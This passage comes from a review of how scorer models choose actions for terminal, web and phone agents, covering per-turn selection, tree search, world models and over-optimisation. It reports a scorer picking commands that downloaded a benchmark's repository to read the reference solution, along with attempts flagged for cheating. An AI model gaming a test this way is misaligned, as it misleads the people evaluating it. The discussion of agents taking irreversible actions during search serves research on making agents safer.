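A candidate's final score is its weighted share of wins, and a narrow loss lowers it only a little because the loss has a small weight. If a candidate wins one comparison 9 to 3 and loses another 5 to 6, the weights are 0.67 and 0.11, and its final score is $0.67/(0.67 + 0.11) \approx 0.86$.

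### One policy with different scorers

In their main experiment, Kang and colleagues kept the policy fixed and varied the scorer. The policy was TMAX-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model trained for terminal work. They ran it three times on each of 98 tasks from TerminalBench-Lite, which include software engineering, data processing and scientific computing. Without selection, it succeeded in 50.0% of the 294 runs.

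| Scorer | Method | Success with 4 candidates | Success with 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first command in a valid format) | – | – | 49.7% |
| TMAX-9B | List | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| TMAX-9B | Each alone | 52.7% | 52.4% |
| TMAX-9B | Pairs | 54.4% | 54.8% |
| TMAX-9B trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgements | Pairs | 55.4% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | List | 64.6% | 68.0% |

Success rose by 18 points when GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, chose among TMAX-9B's proposed actions, without any change to the policy. TMAX-9B must therefore have been proposing many good actions that it didn't usually carry out. When TMAX-9B chose from lists of eight, success was only 51.0%, so most of the possible gain was lost because the scorer wasn't good enough. This fits the earlier check with ToolPRMBench, in which more accurate scorers also produced larger gains.

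An agent that took the first validly formatted command among eight candidates did no better than one without selection, so skipping malformed commands doesn't explain the gains. More candidates also don't make up for a weak scorer. Going from four to eight candidates changed the results by less than two points for every method when TMAX-9B was the scorer, and added 3.4 points when GPT-5.6 Sol was.

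The ranking of the three methods is less certain. With TMAX-9B choosing among eight candidates, the agent succeeded in 150 runs when the candidates were judged as a list, 154 when they were scored separately and 161 when they were compared in pairs, so luck could account for much of the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the gain over no selection is −0.7 to 10.2 points for pairs and 1.4 to 12.9 points for the trained scorer.

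Further tests add evidence that a policy can improve by choosing among its own proposals. Kang and colleagues tried pairwise self-selection in seven more combinations of policy, benchmark and agent software. The success rate rose in six and stayed the same in one. The largest policy, NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra, went from 50.9% to 56.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder set of terminal tasks. The trained scorer's advantage did not carry over to that benchmark, where TMAX-9B reached 26.6% with it and 27.3% with the untrained scorer.

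### Predicting what a command will do

To train the scorer, Kang and colleagues collected about 118,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's pairwise judgements on 244 tasks. TMAX-9B learned to reproduce each judgement's explanation, two ratings and preference. The researchers switched on the changes learned in this training only when the model was scoring, so the policy's proposals didn't change.

On 21 other tasks, the trained scorer and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the same candidate first in 57.8% of situations, up from 38.5% before training. Agreement was 68.1% in the first four turns of an attempt but 54.1% in turns 17 to 32. The later turns are harder to judge, and by then the agent usually has more finished work to lose.

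A related model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then reviewed the remaining disagreements and found 1,810 clear mistakes by the trained scorer. Of these, 67.4% were about what a command or code change would do, or whether it could run in the current environment. Kang and colleagues didn't run the disputed commands, so this figure depends on the judgments of two models from the same company.

One of the mistakes shows how hard the prediction can be. The agent had to start a server on port 9090. One candidate was a Python command that killed every process whose command line contained "9090" or "main.go", then launched the server. But the command itself contained both strings, so it could kill itself before launching the server. On a machine running other work, it could also have killed somebody else's program. The trained scorer flagged the search for processes as broad, yet preferred this candidate by 7 to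 5 because it checked the port and was meant to keep the server running. GPT-5.6 Sol preferred the other candidate by 9 to 2.

A scorer can check a line of algebra from the text alone, but the effect of a command also depends on files, running programs and installed software that the history may not show. Kang and colleagues suggest training scorers on the observed results of commands, or giving them a world model's predictions.

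### Larger policies and shorter attempts

Bhandari and colleagues tested per-turn selection on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 with two larger policies, K2-Horizon and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model. At each turn, a separate general-purpose model (the scorer), either Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, chose one action from a list. The agents attempted every task four times in each configuration. The success rates below combine both scorers' results, and ranges show where the scorers differed.

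| Policy | Candidates | Success | Average turns | Tokens written, relative to no selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon | 1 | 73.3% | 70 | 1.0 |
| K2-Horizon | 4 | 77.9% | 41 | 3.6–3.9 |
| K2-Horizon | 8 | 76.7% | 34–37 | 5.6–6.3 |
| Qwen3.6 | 1 | 47.5% | 65 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.6 | 4 | 52.8% | 40 | 5.2–5.7 |
| Qwen3.6 | 8 | 55.2% | 34 | 8.2–8.7 |

Both policies finished more tasks with selection, in roughly 40% to 50% fewer turns. The scorers favoured candidates that edited a file, ran a test or combined several commands over malformed commands and commands that had just failed. K2-Horizon ran out of context in 4.2% of attempts without selection, and almost never with eight candidates. Qwen3.6 improved mainly because it submitted fewer wrong solutions.

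Eight candidates were not reliably better than four. K2-Horizon's success was slightly lower with eight. Qwen3.6 improved only with Kimi K3 as the scorer, going from 189 successful attempts out of 356 with four candidates to 207 with eight. With DeepSeek as the scorer, the count went from 187 to 186.

Selection can also make the agent fail a task that the policy normally solves. In one task, the agent had to merge user data from three files and label the values in a report "source_a", "source_b" and "source_c". Qwen3.6 succeeded in all four attempts without selection. In an attempt with selection, six of the eight candidates used the right labels, but five of those wrote the program without running it. Kimi K3 predicted that the sixth would crash, and chose a candidate that ran its program but used the labels "a", "b" and "c". That program crashed too. The agent fixed the crash, tested the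 report against its own wrong labels, and submitted it. The policy-improvement condition allows such losses.

Despite these results, a developer who can afford to call Kimi K3 at every turn might do better to use it as the policy than as the scorer. Bhandari and colleagues cite public results on the same benchmark in which Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash score about 88% and 90% when they do the tasks themselves. The comparison is rough because those runs used different agent software, but both scores are well above any guided policy's score. This objection doesn't apply to self-selection or trained scorers, but their measured gains are smaller.

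### Choosing taps on a phone screen

In *GAIA*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter scorer for agents that operate phones. It rates each proposed action on its own. (The system is unrelated to the benchmark of research questions also called GAIA.) They ran existing agents on recorded phone tasks and labelled each proposed action by whether it matched the recorded one. This produced about 270,000 examples, split almost evenly between correct and wrong. They then let the scorer guide the agents, added about 80,000 new examples from those runs and trained a second version.

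The scorer labels each of eight candidate actions "correct" or "wrong", with a probability, and the agent takes the one the scorer rates most likely to be correct. On the GUI-Odyssey dataset, the agent UI-TARS 1.5 chose the right action at 32.9% of steps without selection, 47.8% with the first scorer and 50.2% with the second. The scorers were trained on actions proposed by UI-TARS 1.5 and an earlier version of it. With the second scorer, UI-TARS 1.5 gained 17 points and the earlier version gained 13. Three models whose proposals weren't in the training data gained only 3 to 5 points.

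These figures count matches with a recorded action, so they don't measure how many tasks an agent would finish on a live phone. In one example, tapping a Back icon counted as wrong because the recorded action was the phone's own Back command, although both had the same effect. Part of the gain may come from learning which of two equivalent actions the dataset usually contains.

Wang and colleagues present the scorer as a way to prevent irreversible mistakes, but they don't measure how many it prevents. Their selection rule could also let such mistakes through, because the agent carries out the first of the eight candidates even if the scorer rates all eight as wrong. This does no harm on recorded screens, but on a live phone a payment could go through after the scorer had rejected it.

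### What selection costs

In Bhandari and colleagues' tests, the policy, K2-Horizon, wrote 2.7 times as much text when it drew four candidates at each turn instead of one. The increase was less than fourfold because its attempts were shorter. The scorer's output brought the total to 3.6 times or more. These ratios exclude the text that the models read, and the scorer rereads the whole history at every turn.

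The number of tokens used depends heavily on how candidates are compared. With eight candidates, TMAX-9B wrote about 600 tokens per run when it chose from lists, 7,000 when it scored candidates separately and 126,000 when it compared pairs. When the trained scorer selected each action, the agent succeeded as often in one attempt as it did by choosing the best of five finished attempts, at about a third of the estimated price. Developers can combine the two approaches if they can reset the environment. Adding per-turn selection to choosing the best of three finished attempts raised the success rate from 55.1% to 66.3%.

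Judging each pair more times doesn't always help. When the trained scorer judged each pair five times instead of once, it generated five times as much text and success fell from 57.1% to 53.4%, though the drop may be due to chance.

It is also unclear whether a scorer should write out its reasons before choosing. A version of TMAX-9B that answered with a single letter did slightly better than one that explained its choices, and cost over a fifth less. The single-letter version did slightly worse with the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter TMAX models. Wang and colleagues found that a phone scorer that reasoned first was right 70.8% of the time, compared with 83.6% for one that answered directly. But they trained the reasoning version on 30,000 examples and the direct one on about ten times as many, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

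The delay can be modest if the calls run in parallel. In Wang and colleagues' system, a step took 3.3 seconds with eight candidates and 1.5 seconds with one. On long terminal tasks the delays add up, and the share of Qwen3.6's attempts that hit the eight-hour limit rose from 2.0% to 4.4%. Both terminal studies suggest choosing among candidates at only some turns to reduce computation, but neither tested this.

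### Progress and risky actions

Bhandari and colleagues asked the scorer for the candidate "most likely to make correct, genuine progress toward completing the task". Their prompt includes warnings against repeating failed actions and submitting too early, but none about damage. Kang and colleagues told the scorer to give destructive actions the lowest rating when it scored candidates separately or in pairs. Their list prompt, which GPT-5.6 Sol used, lacks that instruction but does tell the scorer to respect any prohibitions in the task.

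All of Kang and colleagues' prompts also favour actions that change something over actions that only gather information. This helps an agent that keeps rereading the same files, but on the shared drive it would favour deleting "archive" over listing its contents. In one case they describe, a task's written rule contradicted its worked example. The scorer rated rewriting the program above investigating the contradiction, and the new program failed a test.

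Bhandari and colleagues measured a similar shift. Compared with random choice, their scorers chose fewer commands that only read or inspect files, and chose longer commands that chained several operations together. An attempt with half as many turns may therefore change just as much on the computer. The scorer also has fewer chances to step in, because it judges a chained command only once, before any of its parts run.

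Asking for progress can also lead a scorer to pick an illegitimate shortcut. On one ambiguous task, the scorer chose a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, reasoning that the expected answer was probably there. Over the next few turns, it chose commands that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution. Such cases were rare. A model reviewed all 2,300 successful attempts and flagged 17 for cheating, at similar rates whether or not a scorer selected the actions.

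The terminal agents worked in isolated test environments, where deleting a file harms no one. Kang and colleagues state that their results concern task completion and don't establish that the chosen commands are safe. They recommend keeping restricted permissions, isolation and human approval for irreversible actions.

The only direct evidence on risk is Bhandari and colleagues' review for "risky actions", which found no statistically significant change for either policy. Without selection, the review covered only 36 attempts per policy and flagged about one K2-Horizon attempt and three or four Qwen3.6 attempts. It also looked for files that the agent overwrote or deleted without checking. The share flagged for this fell by one or two percentage points for K2-Horizon. For Qwen3.6, it fell by one point with four candidates and by eight points with eight candidates. None of these changes was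 statistically significant.

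## Searching several steps ahead

Tree search looks further ahead than per-turn selection because it explores several steps of multiple action sequences before the agent commits to one. It can discover that a first action leads to better or worse results than it seemed to promise. But it also relies on the scorer more often, and a wrong score can keep it from ever examining some sequences.

### One wrong score in a small tree

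The three candidates on the shared drive can serve as the first branches of a tree. Suppose that "archive" also contains a large folder of video exports, which the team could easily produce again. Deleting only the exports would free enough space and do no harm. (The scores are illustrative.)

| Branch | Action | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | List the contents of "archive" with their sizes | 0.81 |
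| B | Delete "archive" | 0.64 |
| C | List the top level of the drive again | 0.22 |
| A1 | After A, open the folder of video exports | 0.45 |
| A2 | After A, sort the files by date | 0.50 |

A1 is on the good route and deserves about 0.90, so its score of 0.45 is a serious error.

Best-first search keeps a list, called the frontier, of branches it has found but not yet extended. It always extends the branch with the highest score by finding out what the action leads to and adding the next candidates to the frontier. It starts with A, which adds A1 and A2. The highest remaining score is now 0.64, for B, so the search extends B, the deletion. The drive then has plenty of free space, and the next candidate is to report the task as finished, which the scorer gives 0.97. The search stops there and chooses the deletion. If A1 had scored 0.90, the search would have continued to the exports instead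 of extending B.

B's score never changed. Unlike per-turn selection, best-first search keeps rejected actions in the frontier, so it can return to one as soon as the scores on the route chosen instead fall below that action's score.

Many searches also limit the size of the frontier. If the search in this example kept only the two best branches, it would keep B and A2 and permanently discard A1. *PAC-CF* (2026), a paper on calibrating such pruning, points out that every tree search has to decide which scored branches it may still extend. Beam search limits the frontier strictly, extending a fixed number of branches one step at a time and discarding the rest.

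Monte Carlo tree search depends less on any single score. It repeatedly walks down the tree, adds a new branch, estimates its value, and updates the averages of all the branches above it. The classic version gets the estimate from a rollout, but a scorer can supply it instead. At each point the search picks the action with the highest value of

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

as *M$^2$-Miner* (2026), a system that collects training data for phone agents, sets out. Here $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ is the average value found so far after taking action $a$ in situation $s$. $N(s)$ counts the visits to that situation, and $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has tried the action there. The second term is a bonus for rarely tried actions, and $c$ sets its size.

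Let $c = 1$, and suppose the search has tried A, B and C once each and got the values in the table. Their totals are 1.86, 1.69 and 1.27, so the search follows A and adds A1. A1's wrong score of 0.45 pulls A's average down from 0.81 to 0.63. The totals are now 1.46 for A, 1.82 for B and 1.40 for C, so the search moves to B, where it finds a value of 0.97. After two more visits to B with the same result, A's bonus has grown enough for the search to return to A, where it may still find the exports. Averaging can therefore correct an isolated error like A1's, but not the error on B, because everything after the deletion gets a high score for the same bad reason.

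The bonus also makes the standard algorithm try every candidate once, however badly the scorer rates it, because an untried action has a count of zero and therefore an infinite bonus. *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search* (2026) notes that with small budgets the bonus dominates, and the search extends unpromising branches before it can go deeper into good ones. In a board game this only wastes time, but if trying an action means carrying it out, the search could delete the contracts even if the scorer gave the deletion 0.01.

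### Carrying out actions and going back

In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) ran best-first search on simulated websites. GPT-4o scored the page the agent had reached instead of a proposed action. It judged 20 times whether the task was complete (1), on track (0.5) or failing (0), and the program averaged these scores. The search then took the highest-scoring page from the frontier, had the policy propose five actions, and carried out all five to reach new pages. To return to an earlier page, the program reset the site and replayed the actions that led there, because the browser's back button can lose typed text and the scroll position.

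The search raised the success rate of a GPT-4o agent from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a set of 910 web tasks, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena. Better-engineered agents without search had already reached 45.7% on WebArena, so the search was improving a weak agent. The gain depended heavily on the scorer's quality. On 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks, the agent succeeded 24.5% of the time without search. With search, it succeeded 28.5% of the time when the scorer judged each page once, 37.0% when it judged each page 20 times, and 43.5% when the benchmark's own success test replaced the scorer.

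With a limit of 20 pages, one search can carry out up to 95 candidate actions, not counting the replays. Suppose one proposal in 200 is harmful, independently of the others. The search then has a 38% chance of carrying out at least one harmful action, compared with 2.5% for an agent that takes five actions without searching. Even a perfect scorer would not prevent the first harmful action, because the search carries out each action before the scorer rates the resulting page.

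Koh and colleagues write that real use would require keeping destructive actions, such as placing an order, out of the search. They suggest a classifier that predicts which actions are destructive, or a constraint built into the scorer. In the algorithm as they describe it, the constraint would come too late, because the scorer rates the confirmation page only after the agent has placed the order. The check has to come before the action, so it can make the same mistakes as any scorer that judges an action without seeing its result.

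*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) builds such a check into a tree search. Simple rules flag most button clicks and presses of the Enter key as possibly destructive, and the search tries safe actions first. When the agent carries out a flagged action, a program inspects the browser's network traffic for requests that usually change data on the server. If it finds one, the search discards all earlier pages and starts a new tree from the current page. This stops the agent from returning to pages that are no longer valid, but it doesn't undo the change.

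Only about 37% of the flagged actions changed data, so most of the flags were false alarms. A developer also needs to know how many destructive actions the rules miss. The rules treat links as safe, for example, so they would miss a link that deletes an item when the agent clicks it.

WebOperator also replays actions in a second browser tab when it goes back, and gives up if a page no longer matches its stored copy. Dihan and colleagues call this a reliable backup for cases where the rules fail. It protects the page in the first tab, but both tabs use the same account on the same server, so an order placed in the second tab still goes through.

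### Restoring a saved copy

A program can avoid the replays by saving the environment at each point in the tree and loading the saved copy when the search returns there. *TreeFlex* (2026) saves the environment after each segment of work, often many turns long, and has the model select where to resume. A bad branch then wastes only computing time, provided the copy includes everything the branch changed.

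Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, explain why this often fails. They call an environment non-serializable if a program can't save the environment's state at an arbitrary moment and load it again later. One example is a Docker container, an isolated software environment in which coding agents can edit and run programs. A tool can save running containers, but it isn't guaranteed to preserve the memory that programs share or the channels between them. After a restore, background processes may also lose their links to the processes that started them.

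Replaying every command in a fresh container is slow when the commands include compiling code or running tests. It can also produce a different state from the original, because process timing, the clock and outside systems vary between runs.

Zainullina and colleagues could restart an attempt but not return to the middle of one, so they used two methods that don't require going back. In the first, a trained scorer chose among several candidate actions at each turn. In the second, the same kind of scorer chose among finished attempts, each run from the beginning in a fresh container. On 50 programming problems, a policy that succeeded 22.8% of the time on its own reached 32.4% with per-turn selection, 37.6% with the scorer choosing among ten attempts, and 44.1% with both.

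Better tools may remove some of these obstacles. *Planarian* (2026) proposes that users, agents and the software that runs the agents should all be able to recover earlier states, to explore alternatives and to undo damage. But a saved copy of a machine restores only that machine. If the agent sent an email while exploring one branch, restoring the machine can erase the agent's record of the email but not the recipient's copy, and the agent may send it again.

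The 2025 survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* lists emails, financial trades and doses of medication as actions that search methods of this kind can't handle. It lists web navigation as fully reversible, which is true of simulated sites like those Koh and colleagues used, but not of a live online shop.

### Predicting the results

A world model lets an agent predict the results of actions without taking them. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, an agent that works this way. For each candidate action, a language model describes how the page would change, and GPT-4o rates the predicted course as complete, on track or wrong. The agent takes the action with the best average rating, reads the real page, and repeats the process.

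On 100 tasks on live websites, WebDreamer raised success from 26% to 37%. Tree search wasn't possible there because nobody could reset the sites. On 233 simulated tasks, where tree search was possible, success was 17.6% without lookahead, 23.6% with WebDreamer and 26.2% with tree search. WebDreamer completed about six fewer tasks than tree search, but its agent took only four or five actions per task instead of 10 to 14 and finished in about a quarter of the time.

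Most of the improvement depended on the predictions, since the gain was small when the scorer rated the candidates without them. With the weaker Qwen2-VL-7B as the world model, success on the simulated tasks was 17.2%, no better than without lookahead. Training the same model on 3.1 million examples of how pages change raised success to 21.9%.

The errors of the world model and the scorer add up. Let $s'$ be the real result of an action, $\hat{s}'$ the predicted one, and $Q$ the action's true promise. If $f$ now rates results, the total error in the score is

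$$f(\hat{s}') - Q = \left[f(\hat{s}') - f(s')\right] + \left[f(s') - Q\right]$$

The first bracket is the effect of a wrong prediction, and the second is the scorer's own error on the real result. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 0.10. If they are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.14, and the highest-scoring of eight equally good candidates is overrated by 0.20 on average. With the scorer's error alone, it would be overrated by 0.14. If the two errors are always equal, the average overrating rises to 0.28.

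When the same model predicts an action's result and judges it, as GPT-4o does in the main version of WebDreamer, it may make matching errors in both steps. For example, a model that doesn't recognise a button as a payment button may predict that clicking it leads to a harmless page, and then approve the click.

A world model also can't supply facts the agent hasn't seen. To simulate listing "archive", it would have to invent the file names, so the simulation can't replace looking inside the folder. When simulating the deletion, it could predict the free space correctly and still leave out the contracts, because nothing in the history mentions them.

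Looking further ahead adds more errors. Suppose each predicted step is right 90% of the time, and the scorer is right 90% of the time when the prediction is right. Then the prediction and the score are both right 81% of the time when looking one step ahead, and 66% when looking three steps ahead. Gu and colleagues found that looking two or three steps ahead worked better than not looking ahead, but worse than looking one step ahead. The model tended to generate convenient next actions that weren't available on the predicted page, so all the candidates looked plausible.

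Mendes and Ritter (2025) found the same limit in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter scorer to predict the best next action and its result before rating a page. With a GPT-3.5 policy, success on 500 WebShop tasks rose from 26.4% to 36.6%. Further rounds of training didn't help, because simulating more than one step ahead was hard on these pages.

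A prediction can also leave out the detail that matters. *PrecogUI* (Kang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a method for phone agents, predicts only the type and position of each element on the next screen. Its model gets 89.4% of the types right. An action scores higher the more it changes the layout, unless the predicted layout shows a serious problem, such as a pop-up covering the controls. The paper acknowledges that this rule can misrank confirmation dialogs, where little moves on the screen. This weakness matters because a confirmation is often the last step before an irreversible action. PrecogUI checks such cases after the action and tries to roll back mistakes.

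In a test of VisCritic on 34 phone tasks, the agent succeeded on 24.8% with the check after each action and 21.4% without it. The difference is about one task, so it only weakly supports Qian's advice to check the real screen by default. When the agent can't undo an action, a prediction may still be the best information available before it acts.

### More search, worse results

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared small and large searches on school and competition mathematics. They tested two 7-billion-parameter policies with two kinds of scorer. One estimated the chance that a partial solution would end in the right answer, and the other was a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels.

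Their beam search started each step with $b$ partial solutions, generated eight continuations of each, and kept the $b$ continuations with the highest scores. The comparison method, repeated sampling, generated $b$ complete solutions independently and used no scorer. Either method solved a problem if at least one of its $b$ finished solutions was right. The table shows beam search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, for one policy on competition problems. The last column shows the lead when the training data contained no problems of the hardest level.

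| Scorer | Finished solutions | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level | Hardest level, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Chance of success | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Guided search beats repeated sampling in every comparison when each method produces one solution, but loses in every comparison at 32, even though it generates eight candidate steps for every one it keeps. On the competition problems, repeated sampling caught up with search guided by the success-estimating scorer at four solutions. On school mathematics, it had overtaken PRM-guided search by 16 solutions. Yu and colleagues conclude that the losses grow on harder and less familiar problems. The results for the success-estimating scorer fit that conclusion well. The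 PRM results fit it less clearly, because the loss was larger at the middle difficulty level than at the hardest and barely changed when the hardest level was left out of training.

In 77% to 89% of failed searches that used the success-estimating scorer and kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step, the search at some step discarded every partial solution that could still reach the right answer, because the scorer ranked them all too low. The policy had produced at least one such solution at every step up to and including that one. These percentages are generous, because a partial solution counted as able to reach the right answer if any of its 4 or 16 rollouts succeeded, even by luck.

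Yu and colleagues also tried choosing which partial solutions to keep at random, with only a slight preference for high scores. On the two sets of problems from levels not included in training, this kept a workable partial solution about 11 percentage points more often than taking the top eight. The top eight were probably too similar, so they tended to be wrong together.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) attributes the same kind of decline to the optimizer's curse, which affects beam search at every step. It derives a maximum useful number of candidates, beyond which results may get worse. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) choose steps less rigidly by accepting each one with a probability that depends on its scores, then take a vote among several finished solutions. On average, this was more accurate than beam search on mathematics, science,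 common-sense and logic questions.

These experiments all test reasoning in text, but agents probably lose good branches in the same way, since they also drop branches based on a score and often face unfamiliar tasks. The advantage of repeated sampling over guided search carries over less well, because it depends on making 32 attempts and counting the problem as solved if any one is right. That suits a coding agent with fresh containers and a reliable test. But an agent on a live system usually gets one real attempt, and guided search did better when each method produced only one solution.

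The result can also reverse when an imperfect scorer has to choose among the finished attempts. When Koh and colleagues used the scorer from their tree search to choose among complete attempts, the success rate levelled off at about 30%, while tree search reached 37.0%.

Tests on agents suggest that selection is the bottleneck. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that running more attempts in parallel brought limited gains, because the models were consistently better at producing a good solution than at choosing it. Dihan and colleagues added a plain tree search to an agent that already chose among several actions, and its success rate on 155 web tasks fell from 54.8% to 51.6%, a difference of five tasks that could be chance. Success then rose to 60.0% when they used better rules for choosing which branch to extend and backtracked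 more carefully.

WebOperator's success rate on the full WebArena benchmark also rose steadily with its budget, from 24.4% with 5 steps to 54.6% with 20. Some of that rise must come from tasks that an agent can't finish in five steps, however good its scorer is. Dihan and colleagues didn't test larger budgets in this comparison, so their results don't show whether an agent's success rate would eventually fall, as it did in the mathematical searches.

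## Unfamiliar tools, rare situations and actions that exploit the scorer

Training reduces a scorer's average error over its examples, so a situation that makes up one example in a thousand has very little influence. The scorer can get every such case wrong and lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Other situations are missing from the examples altogether. If a situation comes up in one of 20,000 actions, a random sample of 10,000 training examples has a $(1 - 1/20{,}000)^{10{,}000} \approx 61\%$ chance of not including it. A company whose agents work through 1,000 tasks of 20 turns a day would run into it about once a day. (Numbers without a source are again invented.)

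A scorer's accuracy also changes when the mix of cases changes. Distribution shift occurs when the cases a scorer judges in use differ from those in its training data. Suppose a scorer judges 95% of calls to familiar tools correctly and 50% of calls to unfamiliar ones. If calls to unfamiliar tools make up 2% of a test, it gets 94.1% of the test right. In an office where they make up 40% of calls, it gets 77% right.

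Outdated rules can do similar damage. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) examines checkers for decisions that follow rules written as code. A checker using an old version of the rules that lacked one rule decided 10.1% of 124,416 possible cases wrongly. Real requests might involve the missing rule more or less often than that.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports that reward models' accuracy can fall when the subject, difficulty or format of the solutions changes. Scorers that output only a number are especially prone to this. Developers don't always check for such a drop. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of models that judge robots, lists two evaluations of world models in which nobody had measured the judge's errors on the simulated attempts it was judging.

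### Scorers on tools they were not trained for

On ToolPRMBench's choices between two tool calls, WEB-SHEPHERD and the three scorers built for mathematics averaged 49% to 53%, about what guessing would give. Two of the mathematics scorers did much better on one set of tools than on another. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 29.7% of the GTA choices and 69.4% of the ToolTalk choices, while Math-Shepherd was right on 59.3% and 33.6%. Random guessing would almost never score as low as 29.7% on GTA's 118 choices, so the scorers were not simply guessing. Training on mathematics probably left the mathematics scorers with biases that happen to favor the right call in one set and the wrong call in the other.

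Reward models do less badly on unfamiliar tasks when those tasks are closer to their training data. WEB-SHEPHERD, for example, did almost as well on new websites as on familiar ones. New websites still have menus, buttons and search boxes, which calls to software tools lack.

Li and colleagues trained three scorers from the same Qwen3 model. They trained ToolPRM-GRPO with reinforcement learning, a second scorer to reproduce the correct choice, and a third to reproduce both the correct choice and a short explanation written by GPT-5 mini. The training data for all three included no examples from GTA or ToolTalk.

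| Scorer | Average on BFCL and ToolSandbox | Average on GTA and ToolTalk | Relative change on GTA and ToolTalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 34.0% | 64.9% | – |
| Trained on correct choices | 62.7% | 51.6% | −20.4% |
| Trained on choices and explanations | 70.4% | 56.0% | −13.6% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 79.0% | +21.8% |

Li and colleagues don't name the baseline for the percentages in the last column, but the figures match a comparison with the untrained model. Both scorers trained on worked examples improved greatly on the familiar benchmarks and got worse on the unfamiliar ones. A developer who tested them only on held-out BFCL and ToolSandbox tasks would have concluded that training had helped everywhere.

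Li and colleagues suggest that training on worked examples tends to make a scorer rely on patterns specific to those examples, and that reinforcement learning reduces this. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from one base model and only 204 unfamiliar choices, so the 13.6% drop could be partly chance. ToolPRM-GRPO was also trained on worked examples before reinforcement learning, so the experiment compares worked examples alone with worked examples followed by reinforcement learning.

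Training on invented mistakes can sometimes make up for a lack of real examples. Li and colleagues inserted errors into correct GTA and ToolTalk solutions and trained two of the scorers on the altered solutions. Both scorers improved by more than 22% in relative terms on GTA, but on ToolTalk one got slightly worse and the other barely improved, perhaps because the invented errors there were less like the real ones.

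TOUCAN, one of the benchmarks in *Choosing Before Acting*, has 15,294 different tools and about 3.2 calls per attempt. Collecting one real example of each tool would take almost 4,800 attempts, even if no tool were called twice. As Li and colleagues point out in that paper, a log also records only the call the agent made, so it doesn't show how the alternatives would have turned out. They don't address tools that developers add, remove or update, which they leave to future work.

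### A copy command that breaks the tool's rule

ToolPRMBench's file-copy case shows how familiarity with one tool can mislead a scorer about another. The wrong action, copying the files by their full paths, matches the user's request and would work on an ordinary Linux computer. It fails here only because this version of the copy command, `cp`, requires the agent to change directory first.

A scorer can score the wrong action higher even when its prompt includes the tool's documentation. Language models are trained on many examples in which `cp` takes full paths, but the exception appears only once, in the tool's description.

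Here the mistake does little harm, because the failed call returns an error and the agent can try again. A familiar command that succeeds but has an unfamiliar effect is more dangerous. For example, many file tools move deleted files to a recycle bin, while others erase them at once. A scorer trained on the first kind may rate a permanent deletion as easy to undo.

### Later turns and different policies

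Long tasks create a similar problem, because histories grow more varied with every turn, so fewer training examples resemble them. This may be one reason the trained scorer in *Mid-Harness* agreed less often with GPT-5.6 Sol in later turns.

The mistakes in training data may also differ from those agents usually make. Bu and colleagues compared about 1,500 attempts by 12 computer-using agents with three datasets that developers use to train such agents. The datasets mostly contained simple mistakes that are obvious immediately, such as clicking in the wrong place. The agents made more mistakes in planning or in judging their progress, some of which could be recognised only several steps later.

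The source of the mistakes made a large difference in one of their experiments. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on 90,000 ordinary steps taken by people and 10,000 steps in which someone notices or corrects a mistake. The agent completed 11.5% of the tasks it took over after an error when the 10,000 steps dealt with people's mistakes, and 19.5% when they dealt with agents' mistakes. The experiment tested agents rather than scorers, but a scorer trained on people's mistakes would probably have the same gaps.

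A scorer trained on one policy's proposals can also judge another policy's proposals poorly. Wang and colleagues' phone scorer, for example, helped much less with policies whose proposals were not in its training data.

A better policy can make the scorer worse at catching errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, mostly for mathematics and code. In one study, a checker without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Suppose the weak model is wrong half the time and the strong one a fifth of the time. Wrong answers that pass the check then make up about the same share of both models' output, $0.5 \times 0.32 = 16\%$ for the weak model and $0.2 \times 0.83 \approx 17\%$ for the strong one.

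### Training a policy to get high scores

Choosing the highest-scoring action at each turn favours actions that the reward model overrates, an effect called the optimiser's curse, but it does not change which actions the policy proposes. If developers also train the policy on these scores, it learns to propose overrated actions more often. Over-optimisation occurs when this training raises scores while real quality stops improving or falls.

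The effect can be large even when the training includes a penalty for changing the policy. Choudhury trains the policy to maximise its expected score minus $\beta$ times a measure of its distance from the previous policy. For a single turn, the best solution to that problem is

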